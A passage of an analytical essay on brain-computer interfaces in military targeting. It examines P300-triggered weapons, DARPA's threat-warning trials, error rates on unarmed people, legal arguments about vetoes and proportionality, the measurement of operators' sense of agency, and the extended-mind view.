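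These features don't give the operator more time. If the operator has 28 seconds left and is too overloaded to open three messages, a light and a button will not help much. The headset would then do better to leave the messages where they are and recommend passing the truck to a colleague or holding the strike.

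## Is a shot triggered before awareness a human decision?

Filters, prompts and brain stimulation influence an operator who still has to approve the strike. A reactive BCI could remove that step by detecting the brain's automatic response to a target and firing before the operator was aware of seeing anything. Such weapons are hypothetical. Researchers have used the same brain response in experiments to sort pictures and alert people, and their results suggest it is closer to noticing something than to deciding to shoot it.

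### The brain's response to a rare picture

The experiments use rapid serial visual presentation, in which a person watches a stream of pictures, usually between two and ten a second, and looks for a type of object that appears only occasionally. When the object appears, the brain produces an electrical response called the P300, which software can learn to recognize in recordings from the scalp (Waytowich, Lawhern and colleagues, 2016, *Spectral Transfer Learning Using Information Geometry for a User-Independent Brain-Computer Interface*). *Merging man and machine* (Koecke, 2025) puts the response at about 250 to 500 milliseconds after the picture appears, before the person is aware of the target.

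As with the overload headset, the software is trained on earlier recordings, in this case of a person viewing pictures whose contents the researchers already know. It then scores each new picture and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more targets but causes more false alarms.

Software that reads brain activity can be slower than a button press. *The effect of target and non-target similarity on neural classification performance* (Marathe, Ries and colleagues, 2015) describes an Army experiment in which 17 people typically pressed a button 515 milliseconds after a target appeared, or 603 milliseconds when some of the other pictures looked similar to it. The software analyzed one second of brain activity after each picture, so the button press usually came first. Designers could use a shorter recording, but they would lose part of the signal.

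Reading brain responses is mainly useful for searching through pictures. When ten pictures go by each second, a button press comes several pictures late, so it is hard to tell which one prompted it. Software can match a brain response to a picture more precisely, which lets people search far more pictures than they could by studying them one at a time.

### DARPA's threat-warning system

DARPA had already funded this method for intelligence analysts. UCSD (2007) reported on a prototype built by a team from several Californian universities. It presented bursts of overhead imagery while recording the viewer's brain activity. In 2008 DARPA started the Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System, a program to help soldiers spot distant threats. HRL Laboratories' *HRL in Phase III Development of World's First "Cognitive-Neural" Binocular Threat-Warning System* (2011) describes the contractor's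 head-worn design. The system DARPA eventually tested had a 120-megapixel camera on a tripod, software that picked out possible targets, and a cap that recorded the operator's brain signals.

The camera and software alone produced 810 false alarms an hour, according to DARPA's *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (2012), because a passing bird or a swaying branch can look like a threat. When an operator wearing the cap viewed the images at about ten a second, false alarms fell to five an hour, and the system recognized 91% of targets. With a commercial radar added, it detected every target in the tests. DARPA said soldiers using existing binoculars, cameras and portable radars missed at least 47% of targets.

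The five false alarms are hard to interpret because DARPA gave the figure "out of a total of 2,304 target events per hour" without defining a target event. If the term covers every event that operators judged, the false-alarm rate was about 0.2%. If it covers only real targets, the test had far more targets than most battlefields do.

The software cued images for the operator to review, and the cap recorded when the operator detected a threat, as HRL Laboratories' *DARPA Announces Success of Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System (CT2WS)* (2011) also describes. The system did not fire anything, so a soldier who received a false alarm could look again and see a bird. If the cap had been connected to a machine gun, the same errors would have caused five unjustified bursts of fire an hour.

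Ries, Gibson and colleagues (2014), in *Progress Toward Adaptive Integration and Optimization of Automated and Neural Processing Systems*, built a human check into a simulated patrol. A computer drove a vehicle through a city and stopped at each intersection, where the operator looked for an armed person. At half of the intersections, the operator searched by steering a camera. At the others, the operator watched a rapid stream of preselected pictures, and the software then showed the three highest-scoring pictures for the operator to confirm. At five pictures a second, 14 people found the target in an average of 14 seconds, compared with 38 seconds by camera, and were about equally accurate. In a smaller test at two pictures a second, the picture stream saved no time.

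### Armed and unarmed people

Spotting a person is easier than establishing that the person is a lawful target. Marathe and colleagues tested the difference by showing pictures of a simulated desert city at two per second. Most showed only the background, and a few showed an armed person, the target. One condition also included occasional pictures of unarmed people.

When the pictures included no unarmed people, the software misclassified fewer than 10% of the targets and fewer than 10% of the background pictures. When the researchers added unarmed people, it mistook 39% of them for armed ones, according to Marathe, Files and colleagues (2017) in *Heterogeneous Systems for Information-Variable Environments (HIVE)*, an Army report that includes the same experiment. Koecke cites median error rates of 5 to 12% from this report, but the error rate for unarmed people matters most for distinction.

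The timing of the signals may explain the mistakes. Between about 200 and 400 milliseconds after the picture appeared, the brain responded similarly to armed and unarmed people, and differently to the background. The responses to the two groups diverged only later. The researchers suggest that the early response may reflect a reaction to anything new, and the later response the selection of a target. A weapon that fired on the earliest usable signal might therefore fire simply because someone had appeared.

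Raising the software's confidence threshold cut errors on targets and background almost to zero, but the error rate for unarmed people stayed high. The experiment is about a decade old, and newer software might be better at separating unarmed people from targets. But it could only use differences present in the brain signals, and there were few in the first 400 milliseconds.

### Koecke's two systems

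Koecke's reactive weapon would show the soldier the same kind of rapid picture stream, in this case of an unmanned vehicle's surroundings. The vehicle's machine gun would fire as soon as the computer detected the soldier's automatic response to a target. The soldier could disconnect from the gun at any time, but could not stop a shot once the response had triggered it. In Koecke's active version, the gun would fire only when the soldier imagined pressing a button.

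She considers the active version lawful because the soldier can hesitate and look around before giving the command. She borrows an example from Noel Sharkey, a critic of autonomous weapons, in which a man without a uniform fires a rifle near a platoon. He looks like an attacker but has just killed a wolf that took one of his goats. A soldier with an active BCI might wait long enough to find this out, while with a reactive one, the sight of the rifle could be enough to fire the gun.

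Koecke's case against the reactive version rests on predictability. Additional Protocol I does not mention meaningful human control, but she argues that soldiers need it to follow the rules on distinction and proportionality. Soldiers who intend to attack only lawful targets must be able to ensure with reasonable certainty that they do. Testing might seem to provide that certainty, since soldiers could respond to targets in a simulation, then review the same scenes slowly to check whether they agreed with their automatic responses.

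She thinks a good test record is not enough, because the duty to take constant care to spare civilians continues after testing ends. She also sees an obvious precaution in letting the same soldier decide consciously, and rejects the reply that combat moves too fast for this. She therefore requires that the soldier be able to supervise and cancel the automatic response. Applying Kwik's model, she finds that a trained soldier could understand the device and choose when to use it, but could not abort an attack, because the response that fires the gun comes before awareness. Without a veto, the soldier cannot stop the gun from firing at a civilian or firing when the expected harm would be excessive. She concludes that the reactive weapon would violate both rules in normal use.

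Her premise that the reactive system cannot follow the rules better than the active one is too strong. Marathe and colleagues point out that software reading brain signals can sometimes classify a picture correctly when the person's own response was wrong. This is a good reason to use the signal as a warning, since it might draw the operator's attention to a child they had missed, but it does not show that the signal would make a better trigger.

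Whether the soldier has a veto also depends on the design. The gun could wait two seconds after the response, show the soldier the picture, and fire unless the soldier canceled. Koecke acknowledges that her division into active and reactive BCIs is simplified and that researchers are working on hybrids. A safer hybrid would use the automatic response to find a possible target and require an imagined button press to fire, so the gun wouldn't fire if the soldier did nothing.

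That difference matters because people often fail to notice pictures that come shortly after a target, an effect called the attentional blink. A soldier who had just spotted a rifle might miss the child in the next picture and fail to cancel the shot. Marathe and colleagues avoided the effect by following every target with at least two background pictures, which an army could not arrange on a battlefield.

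### Does applying the law require language?

In *Weaponising Neurotechnology*, the legal scholar Gregor Noll (2014) argues that people need imagination, reasoning and language to apply the law of war, which is a higher standard than having a chance to cancel a shot. He finds it hard to see how anyone could subconsciously and quickly make the forecasts and comparisons that proportionality requires. Distinction also takes more than perception, because the soldier has to compare what they see with legal criteria and should ideally be able to justify the decision afterwards.

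Noll regards conversation as part of applying the law of war. Armies have legal advisers talk to commanders because, in his view, nobody can reduce distinction and proportionality to a script. He imagines researchers recording legal experts' brain activity while the experts judge simulated attacks, then programming a weapon with the results. The program might reproduce the experts' usual answers, but it would leave out the discussion with colleagues through which people develop legal knowledge.

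Noll's argument implies that users of a brain-triggered weapon cannot apply the law unless a human reviews each attack, and that an adequate review would use up the time the weapon was meant to save. He also doubts that reviewers would be willing to overrule the system, because they would tend to trust a result that seemed to come straight from the brain and would know that their own deliberation was slowing the weapon down.

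The dilemma applies to time saved between seeing a target and firing, but much less to time saved in searching. In the simulated patrol, people found the target about 24 seconds sooner with the help of brain signals, which leaves time for a careful look at it. Marathe and colleagues estimated that if people in their own experiment labeled the least certain 30% or so of the pictures by eye, and made no mistakes, the error rate for pictures of unarmed people would fall to 20%, but the whole job would take about 60% longer. That error rate is still far too high for firing a weapon, though the extra time may be worth it for sorting pictures.

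Noll and Koecke also assume that the brain can spot a target faster than a computer can. That is now a weak reason to build such weapons, because image-recognition software can label a picture in a small fraction of a second. An army that wants speed might have little use for a human brain in the system.

Koecke agrees with Noll that the reactive weapon is troubling but thinks he demands too much of soldiers, who do not put the law into words before shooting in the heat of combat. She cites the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, which treats proportionality as mainly a question of common sense and good faith and allows a fairly broad margin of judgment.

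Her reply is convincing if Noll means that a lawful decision needs words at the moment of firing. A soldier who sees a rifle swing toward a colleague may shoot without forming a sentence and still act lawfully. But that soldier can stop halfway through the movement if the rifle turns out to be a hoe, and can usually explain afterwards what they saw. An operator whose brain response fired the gun may not know what in the picture caused that response.

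The reply is weaker for proportionality. The P300 indicates that a picture contains something rare or that the viewer was looking for. The experiments give no reason to think it also reflects how many bystanders a burst of fire would kill. An operator searching for armed men might respond in much the same way to an armed man alone in a field as to one in a crowded market. A commander could deal with proportionality beforehand by restricting the gun to an area without civilians, but then the commander would be applying the rule, not the operator.

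### Could testing make the response reliable enough?

The strongest argument for the reactive system is that reliability matters more than awareness. Conscious soldiers make mistakes too, and their awareness does not lessen the harm to the civilians they shoot. If an operator's automatic responses matched their considered judgment 999 times in 1,000, requiring a veto might lead to more deaths. Nobody can rule out every unlawful shot by conscious soldiers, so the fact that testing cannot do so for the reactive system is not a sufficient objection.

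A bigger problem, which also affected the overload headset, is that even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when the thing to be detected is rare. In simulations of rapid presentation, Marathe and colleagues used an 80% detection rate with a 2% false-alarm rate as an example of good performance, and 99% with 1% as an example of excellent performance. Suppose an operator views 10,000 pictures, which takes about 17 minutes at ten a second. In the DARPA program data that Waytowich and colleagues used, one clip in ten contained a target, but on a quiet road the figure might be one picture in 1,000.

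| Performance | Targets in 10,000 pictures | Targets detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1,000 | 800 | 180 | 18% |
| Excellent | 1,000 | 990 | 90 | 8% |
| Good | 10 | 8 | 200 | 96% |
| Excellent | 10 | 10 | 100 | 91% |

On the quiet road, a system with excellent performance would still raise false alarms on 1% of the 9,990 pictures without a target, producing about 100 false alarms and ten correct detections. It would classify 99% of the pictures correctly, but if every detection triggered a shot, ten of every eleven shots would be wrong. For nine shots in ten to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 9,000.

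This would still be useful as a warning system, because a person would have 110 pictures to check instead of 10,000. If it triggered a weapon, it would fire about 100 times at things that were not targets. Many of them might be birds or branches. But if 100 of the pictures showed unarmed people, and the system was as poor at recognizing them as the software in the Army experiment, it would shoot at about 39 of them.

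Designers could require two or three responses to the same object before the gun fired. This would greatly reduce false alarms if the errors were independent, but an unarmed person who looks armed in one picture will probably look armed in the next. Waiting for more responses would also use up some of the time the weapon was supposed to save.

Testing would have to cover the conditions in which operators work. When Ries and colleagues had ten people watch two streams of pictures at once, the probability that the software would score a target above a non-target fell to 69%, from about 80% with one stream. In another of their experiments, hard-to-see targets scored lower, so the signal was weakest where an operator most needed a second look. A test also uses a fixed definition of a target, but a fighter who surrenders is no longer a target. Testers would have to show that an operator's automatic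 response to a man with a rifle changes as soon as he raises his hands.

If a system passed all these tests, it might protect civilians as well as a conscious soldier does. Even then, the operator would have decided only to connect to the gun, knowing its record, and not to fire the individual shot. Responsibility could be traced to that choice and to the commander who approved it. The same is true of someone who activates an autonomous weapon, which seems the right comparison because the operator's brain would be working as one of the weapon's sensors.

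### Libet and the time needed for a veto

A skeptic could reply that no decision is conscious in the way Koecke wants, because the brain starts preparing every action before the person knows about it. The usual evidence comes from *Time of Conscious Intention to Act in Relation to Onset of Cerebral Activity (Readiness-Potential)* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983), in which people moved a hand whenever they felt like it and noted the position of a spot circling a clock face when they first felt the urge. A slow build-up of brain activity, called the readiness potential, began about 550 milliseconds before the movement. By their own reports, people felt the urge only about 200 milliseconds before it.

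Libet thought people still had control because they could veto a movement after becoming aware of the urge to make it. He found that people who had prepared to move at a set time could cancel at the last moment. Critics objected that canceling a planned movement on instruction is different from vetoing a spontaneous urge, and that the veto might itself have unconscious causes.

Other researchers doubt that the build-up represents a decision at all. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, showed that random fluctuations in brain activity could produce the same average pattern if people tended to move when a fluctuation crossed a threshold. On this account, the decision comes long after the build-up starts. Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2016), in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated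 movements*, used a BCI to detect the readiness potential and show people a stop signal. People could often cancel the movement after the build-up had begun, until about 200 milliseconds before the movement started.

None of these experiments involved looking for targets. The readiness potential comes before a movement that people start by themselves, while the P300 follows a picture, so Libet's timings do not transfer directly to a reactive BCI. But the experiments do show why the interval before an action matters. A finger takes time to reach a trigger, and the person can stop for most of that time. A gun that fires on the brain's first response removes that interval and, if Libet was right, the stage at which conscious control operates. If his critics are right that early brain activity need not be a decision, the gun could fire before the operator has made one.

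The operator with forty seconds to decide about the truck beside the farmhouse would gain almost nothing by firing half a second sooner. The time allowed for a veto would need to be much longer than the fraction of a second in which people can stop their own hand, because the operator has to look again and work out whether the figure is carrying a rifle or a hoe. Designers could set this time by testing how long tired operators take to notice that their first impression was wrong.

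## Can an operator's sense of control be measured and trusted?

A veto only helps an operator who notices that something needs stopping, and people are not always good at telling whether they or a machine caused an action. Psychologists call the feeling of causing an action and its results the sense of agency. After a disputed strike, investigators may rely on this feeling by asking the operator whether they were in control. Designers may also treat an operator's confidence as proof that a device leaves the human in charge.

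People can feel in control when they are not. *Mine Works Better*, a study of brain–computer interfaces in virtual reality, describes earlier experiments in which people tried to trigger a device by imagining a movement. The software produced successes without using their brain signals, yet they still felt a sense of agency. People can also feel less in control than they are. Experiments suggest that people who press a key on someone else's orders often feel less agency than when nobody gave an order, even though they cause the result and could have pressed a different key.

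### Asking people and timing them

The simplest measure is self-report, in which people rate how much they caused an action. But people sometimes take credit for results that differ greatly from what they did, especially when the results are good. A court would want to hear what the operator thought, but an operator facing charges has a reason to blame the machine.

Intentional binding is an indirect measure. When people act voluntarily and an effect follows, such as a tone, they tend to perceive the two events as closer together in time than they were. This shortening is usually weaker if something else moves their body, such as a magnetic pulse to the brain that makes a finger twitch, so researchers treat it as a sign of agency. It is hard to fake because most people don't know about it.

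Nagai, Matsui and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding*, measured binding in 48 people using a clock with a single hand that went round every 2.56 seconds. In some blocks, people pressed a switch or heard a tone, then reported where the hand had been at that moment. In others, a tone followed the press by 250 milliseconds, and people reported the time of either the press or the tone. The researchers repeated the test with an electric current that bent the finger onto the switch, and with a sham current that people could feel but that did not move the finger.

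The judgment error is the reported time minus the true time, so it is negative when people place the event too early. The shift is the error for an event in a pair minus the error for the same event on its own. The binding score is the action's shift toward the tone plus the tone's shift toward the action.

| What came before the tone | Error for the action, alone and paired | Error for the tone, alone and paired | Binding score |
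|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary press | −21 ms, then +15 ms | −17 ms, then −102 ms | 36 + 85 = 121 ms |
| Finger moved by the current | +5 ms, then +20 ms | −17 ms, then −89 ms | 15 + 72 = 87 ms |
| Sham current, no movement | +23 ms, then +36 ms | −17 ms, then −74 ms | 13 + 57 = 70 ms |

In the voluntary case, people placed the press 15 milliseconds late and the tone 102 milliseconds early, so the real gap of 250 milliseconds shrank to 133. Going by their judgments of each event alone, the gap would have been 254. The difference is the score of 121. (The paper's own list of shifts appears to swap the two kinds of current, so these scores come from the average judgments.)

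### What the clock may be measuring instead

The results with the sham current are hard for the theory to explain, because people who did nothing still had a binding score more than half as large as that of people who pressed the switch. Critics argue that binding reflects a belief that one event caused another, whether or not the person did anything. The sham current always came 250 milliseconds before the tone, so people may have learned to treat it as the cause. Nagai and colleagues doubt that this explanation is sufficient and suspect that the design of the experiment also contributed. They cite other experiments in which mechanical actions produced as much binding as voluntary ones.

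They defend this by arguing that the shift in the action reveals intention, while the shift in the tone does not. The action shifted significantly when people pressed the switch themselves (p = 0.029) but not when the current moved the finger (p = 0.0503). One result just inside the usual threshold and another just outside it do not establish that the shift differed between the two conditions.

The scores also vary too much to support a conclusion about any one person. The average shift for a voluntary press was 36 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 110. If the shifts followed a bell curve, more than a third of people's shifts were in the wrong direction, even though they had all pressed the switch on purpose.

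Stimulants could also distort the measurement. In a simpler version of the test, people estimate the interval in milliseconds, and researchers treat a shorter estimate as a stronger sense of agency. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) notes that dopamine is involved in both time perception and agency. If amphetamine speeds up the brain's internal clock, an interval of 500 milliseconds might feel like 550, and an operator on the drug would appear to have lost some agency when only their sense of time had changed. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare voluntary and involuntary actions by the same person on the same dose. None of the experiments described here tested people on stimulants.

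### Automation and orders

Binding is more useful for comparing situations than for judging individuals. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) had 13 people without particular flying expertise supervise a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft blocked the route, avoiding it took three steps: choosing a new heading, entering it and engaging it. At the lowest level of automation, the person did all three. At the next, the computer chose the heading. At the third, it also entered the heading, and the person only pressed a button to engage it. At the highest, the person just watched. A message reported the outcome 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds later, and people estimated the delay.

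With each step up in automation, people's estimates of the delay grew longer and they felt they had done less to cause the maneuver. The average correlation between the two measures was −0.84, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because each person's correlation used only four points and both measures changed steadily with automation. The effect on time estimates disappeared at the shortest delay. Under full automation, people pressed nothing and had to time the delay from a light and a sound instead, so the timing cue changed along with the amount of control.

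The third level closely resembles the situation of the operator watching the truck, since software has already labeled the target and the operator only has to approve the strike. That operator can stop the strike just as easily as someone who found the truck unaided, but will probably feel less that they caused it. This shouldn't reduce their responsibility for approving it. But if people who feel less involved also check less carefully, a designer could treat the weaker feeling as a warning. Berberian and colleagues left the link between sense of agency and performance for later research.

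Orders have a similar effect on civilians. In experiments led by Emilie Caspar, pairs of volunteers took turns giving each other painful electric shocks for money. Sometimes they chose whether to give the shock, and sometimes the experimenter told them what to do. In an early version, volunteers estimated the delay between key press and tone at an average of 367 milliseconds when they chose freely and 426 milliseconds when they followed orders.

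Caspar and colleagues then compared 39 Belgian civilian students with 38 first-year officer cadets. The students showed the same difference between choosing freely and obeying. The cadets' estimates were about as long in both conditions, which suggests a weaker sense of agency even over their own choices. It did not matter whether a uniformed officer or a civilian gave the orders. In a second study, 27 privates resembled the junior cadets, while 30 senior cadets with about five years of officer training resembled the civilians. The researchers suggest that training people to be accountable may restore their sense of agency. They regard this as tentative because they compared different people rather than following the same people over time. Selection does not seem to explain the senior cadets' stronger sense of agency, because the junior cadets who stayed in training had a weaker sense of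 agency than those who left.

If a court used such scores to measure guilt, a private who freely chose to hurt someone would seem less responsible than a lieutenant who did the same. That would be absurd, but the difference in scores may still be useful to people who train operators. *Only giving orders?* reports that people who commanded someone else to act also had a weaker implicit sense of agency than people who chose and acted themselves. A commander could therefore order a strike, and an operator carry it out, without either of them having a strong sense of causing it.

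Refusing an order does not necessarily restore a person's sense of agency. According to *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (2025), officer cadets who disobeyed orders had a weaker implicit sense of agency than disobedient civilians, even when the cadets disobeyed for another person's benefit. An operator who vetoes a strike under pressure exercises a great deal of control, even if an interval estimate indicates a weak sense of agency.

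### Brain-controlled hands

In *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021) tested whether people feel less agency when they act through an active BCI, without using their muscles. Participants first pressed a key with their own finger. Later they imagined moving their right hand, and a robotic hand pressed the key when software detected the imagined movement. The 27 people in the analysis gave similar average estimates of the delay between the key press and the tone that followed, whichever hand pressed the key. The researchers took this as evidence that agency does not depend on sensations from the muscles.

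But averaging hides opposite differences at the shortest and longest delays. At the shortest, people estimated 210 milliseconds with their own hand and 290 with the robotic one. At the longest, they estimated 624 with their own hand and 541 with the robotic one. They seem to have been less sensitive to the actual delay when using the robotic hand, so equal averages are poor evidence of equal agency. Caspar and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no involuntary condition for comparison.

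People's ratings of their own control were more informative than their interval estimates. Participants whose brain signals the software classified more accurately felt more in control, although nobody had told them their scores. In a second study with 30 new volunteers, the software classified about 60% of signals correctly, compared with 50% expected by chance. Across trials, felt control and interval estimates were only weakly correlated (about −0.11). An air force should listen to an operator who says that a headset generally works badly for them, but these results give little reason to trust either measure to show whether the operator intended a particular shot.

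The most detailed evidence comes from a man paralyzed by a spinal injury, who had 96 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the hand. In *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces* (Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues, 2022), he attempted one of four hand movements, and software decoded the attempt. The system then showed him the movement on a virtual hand, produced it by stimulating his muscles, or did both. On half the trials, the researchers made the system produce the opposite movement.

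When he could feel the movement but not see it, he said he was in control on 97.5% of trials with the correct movement and 8.8% of trials with the opposite one. When he could only see it, the figures were 93.8% and 5.2%. He said he was in control on 69% of trials when the movement felt right but looked wrong, and on 52% when it looked right but felt wrong.

He was therefore very good at noticing an obvious error. He was also an expert who had used the system for two years, and opening a hand is easy to distinguish from closing it. If a gun fired half a second early at the target the operator was already considering, the result would be roughly what the operator expected, so the error could be much harder to notice.

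*Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (Bertoni, Noel and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the same man's recordings, focusing on the trials in which sight and feeling conflicted. His answers partly depended on the phase of a slow brain rhythm about a quarter of a second before the movement. Healthy people wearing electrode caps showed a related pattern. These are correlations, but they suggest that two operators could see a device do the same thing and disagree about who did it, or that one operator could judge the same action differently on two occasions.

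Designers can also strengthen the feeling of control by making a device appear to work better. *Mine Works Better* describes an experiment in which people controlling a robot rated their agency at 3.1 out of 7 when it responded correctly 80% of the time. When the researchers added false successes to raise the apparent rate to 90%, the rating rose to 4.6. After a wrongful strike, investigators should therefore take an operator's "I didn't do that" seriously if the device made an obvious error. "I did that" is weaker evidence, because people can come to believe it when the outcome merely matches what they wanted.

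### Moving the finger first

Electrical muscle stimulation can move a person's finger before they would have moved it themselves, but if the current comes too early, people feel that the machine acted for them. *Preemptive Action* (Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes, 2019) aimed to speed up reactions without fully compromising the sense of agency. A related paper, *Demonstrating preemptive reaction* (Nishida, Kasahara and Lopes, 2019), reported that stimulating the muscles 160 milliseconds after a visual signal made reactions 80 milliseconds faster, and people retained a sense of agency. *Preserving Agency During Electrical Muscle Stimulation Training Speeds up Reaction Time* (Kasahara, Takada and colleagues, 2021) found that people who had trained this way were still 8.1 milliseconds faster just after the researchers removed the device. *Primed Action* (Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes, 2025) pursued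 the same goal with techniques that include magnetic brain stimulation.

The sense of control probably survives because the device does what the person was about to do anyway. In a reaction test where pressing is always correct, the device changes only the timing. When the operator may have to hold fire, changing the timing can also change the decision. Suppose an operator's finger would reach the trigger 600 milliseconds after a figure swings something toward the camera, and the operator needs about 200 milliseconds to stop a movement. The operator can hold fire by recognizing within 400 milliseconds that the object is a hoe. If the device advances the press to 520 milliseconds, the operator has to recognize the hoe within 320 milliseconds, assuming they can resist the current. If recognition comes between 320 and 400 milliseconds, the device would cause a shot that the operator would otherwise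 have canceled. The operator might still remember the shot as their own because they had started to take it.

In *myo action*, Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to earlier devices. They argue that these systems forced one outcome on users and overrode their intentions, and they ask what happens if the user has decided not to hit. Their own system monitors electrical activity in the muscles and speeds up an action based on what the user intends. This is an improvement for someone who never meant to press. It offers less protection to someone who starts to press and then sees the hoe, because faster movement leaves less time to stop.

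After their clock experiment, Nagai and colleagues applied the current at six times during a voluntary press, chose a time at which binding still occurred, and found that current applied then made the press faster. This is a sensible way to design a training aid, but once engineers have adjusted a device until people feel in control, the manufacturer can't use that feeling as evidence that people are in control.

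Testers could include trials in which the correct response is to keep still, then count how often the device makes the person press and how many of those presses the person later claims as their own. After a real incident, investigators would need the device's record of when it stimulated the muscle, since the operator may not know. If the shot fell within those lost 80 milliseconds, much of the responsibility would lie with whoever chose the setting.

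### Neural logs as evidence of a deliberate act

If operators can be wrong about their own actions, a recording of their brain activity may seem more objective than their accounts. Gielas proposes logging operators' stress and mental load, which might help investigators judge whether an action was deliberate, informed and voluntary, and tell an honest mistake from intentional misconduct. This is plausible for some questions, since a log showing that the operator was falling asleep would support a claim that they had not noticed a child.

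It is much harder to show that someone acted deliberately. A soldier may be calm or stressed whether murdering a prisoner or making an honest mistake. A measure of stress also does not reveal whether the operator believed the target was a fighter or a civilian, which prosecutors would have to prove.

Software that decodes intentions directly would also make errors. Salvaris and Haggard (2014), in *Decoding Intention at Sensorimotor Timescales*, decoded whether 12 people intended to move their left or right hand with just over 83% accuracy. The decoder chose between two known options, and newer decoders may do better. If a decoder could recognize an intention to fire with the same accuracy, and other evidence suggested a one-in-ten chance that a shooting was deliberate, a positive reading would multiply the odds by 0.83 ÷ 0.17, or about 4.9. The odds would rise from 1:9 to about 4.9:9, and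 the probability from 10% to about 35%. That might justify further investigation but would fall far short of proof.

The time at which a log records an intention is also uncertain. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, worked with the same implanted man as Serino. He squeezed a ball whenever he felt the urge, and used a clock to report when he had intended to move, when he had moved or when he heard a tone that followed. On average, he placed his intention 71 milliseconds before the movement. The decoder first detected an intention about 70 milliseconds before it, but the decoder and the man disagreed on individual trials. The decoder's time also depended on a threshold the researchers chose. An error of a tenth of a second hardly matters when an operator has forty seconds to decide, but it could determine the verdict in a dispute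 over whether a device fired before the operator decided.

A more serious error could arise after a malfunction. Serino and colleagues found that once the man felt his hand move, the activity in his motor cortex resembled the movement the device had produced more than the one he had intended. If something similar happened with a weapon interface, investigators examining logs from just after a shot might mistake the machine's action for the operator's intention. A headset might not record the same pattern as implanted electrodes, but developers would need to rule out this effect before offering such logs to a court.

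Gielas warns that routine storage of neural data could lead to unauthorized surveillance and coercion, and calls for careful consent procedures and legal safeguards. An air force could record an operator's neural data to check for fatigue, then later use it in a promotion decision or to help prosecute the operator. Keeping only the minutes around each use of force, and releasing them only to independent investigators, could limit these risks. Defense lawyers would need the raw recording and the decoder, since the threshold and the software's error rate both affect what the log appears to show.

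### Checking feelings against behavior

A better approach is to measure what people feel and what they do in the same test. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) did this with 24 drivers in a simulator, using questions based on the tracking and tracing conditions. The drivers repeatedly overtook other vehicles on a two-lane road at a speed they could not change. In eight of the nine trials, an automated system helped with the steering, and each time it steered toward a motorcyclist without warning, so the driver had to intervene. In four of those trials, the driver and the system both applied force to the wheel throughout. In the other four, the driver took over completely by turning the wheel firmly enough.

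After each trial, the drivers rated their control, their responsibility and whether the car understood their intentions. The researchers had predicted 15 links between these ratings and measures of behavior, but only one held up. Drivers felt less understood when they and the system were pushing the wheel in opposite directions. The system followed a fixed route and never adapted to the drivers, so their feeling of being understood came from comfortable steering.

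Slower reactions to the swerve went with higher ratings of control, which significantly contradicted the predictions. George and colleagues suggest that drivers who react late have to make a larger correction, which may feel more like being in control. However, drivers reacted faster in the shared steering mode than in the other mode, and also tended to feel more in control. Ratings might therefore help a designer choose between two systems but still mislead an investigator about a particular moment.

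The drivers all came from one university community, and the researchers present the results as a trial of the method, not as general findings about automation. They asked one question about each feeling and did not measure how well drivers understood the situation around them. Some drivers said they felt more responsible when they had to supervise or correct the system. An army could make operators feel more responsible by issuing less reliable equipment, but that would be dangerous.

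A similar test for weapon operators could plant errors in simulated strikes, such as a wrong label, a hidden message or a shot that the device triggers early. Testers would record what was on the screen, what the operator did and what the device did before asking the operator who had caused the shot. Suppose an operator fires 150 shots and claims 140 of them (93%), while the device triggers another 50 and the operator claims 40 of those (80%). After a real strike, that operator's claim to have fired would barely help investigators tell whether the operator or the device had done so.

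## Do operator and machine become one decision-maker?

If operators cannot reliably tell their own shots from a device's, it may be a mistake to look for a line between operator and device. Some philosophers think a tool can become part of a person's mind when the person relies on it closely enough. On that view, a headset that labels a truck as military might be doing part of the operator's thinking, and its label would be a human judgment. An army that wanted to automate targeting could use this view to report that a human had still decided.

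### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed this idea, the extended mind, in 1998. Clark retells their best-known example in *Memento's Revenge*. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has mild Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in the notebook and goes too. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it.

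Otto uses his notebook with as little thought as Inga gives to remembering. Nobody says that she believed only that the address was in her memory, which is a reason to reject the natural reply that Otto believed only that it was in his notebook.

The example rests on the parity principle, which holds that a process outside the head counts as thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head. Clark and Chalmers illustrate this with the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to make them fit. A player can turn a shape in imagination or press a button that turns it on the screen. A future player might have an implant that turns it in response to a command from the brain, and a Martian might be born with the same machinery. Most people would agree that the Martian turns the shape in its mind, so it seems arbitrary to deny that the player with the implant does too.

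The philosopher Brie Gertler separates the claim that outside processing can be part of someone's thinking from the more disputed claim that particular beliefs can exist outside the brain. A device that classifies each new vehicle is more like the Tetris implant, while a stored list of enemy vehicles would resemble Otto's notebook.

Clark and Chalmers set three rough conditions for a resource to count as part of a person's mind. It must be reliably available and normally used, the person must trust what it provides more or less automatically, and its information must be easy to get when needed. According to Clark, Otto's notebook and the Tetris implant meet these conditions, a book in a home library does not, and Google on a phone fails the trust condition.

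### An operator with an alert in the brain

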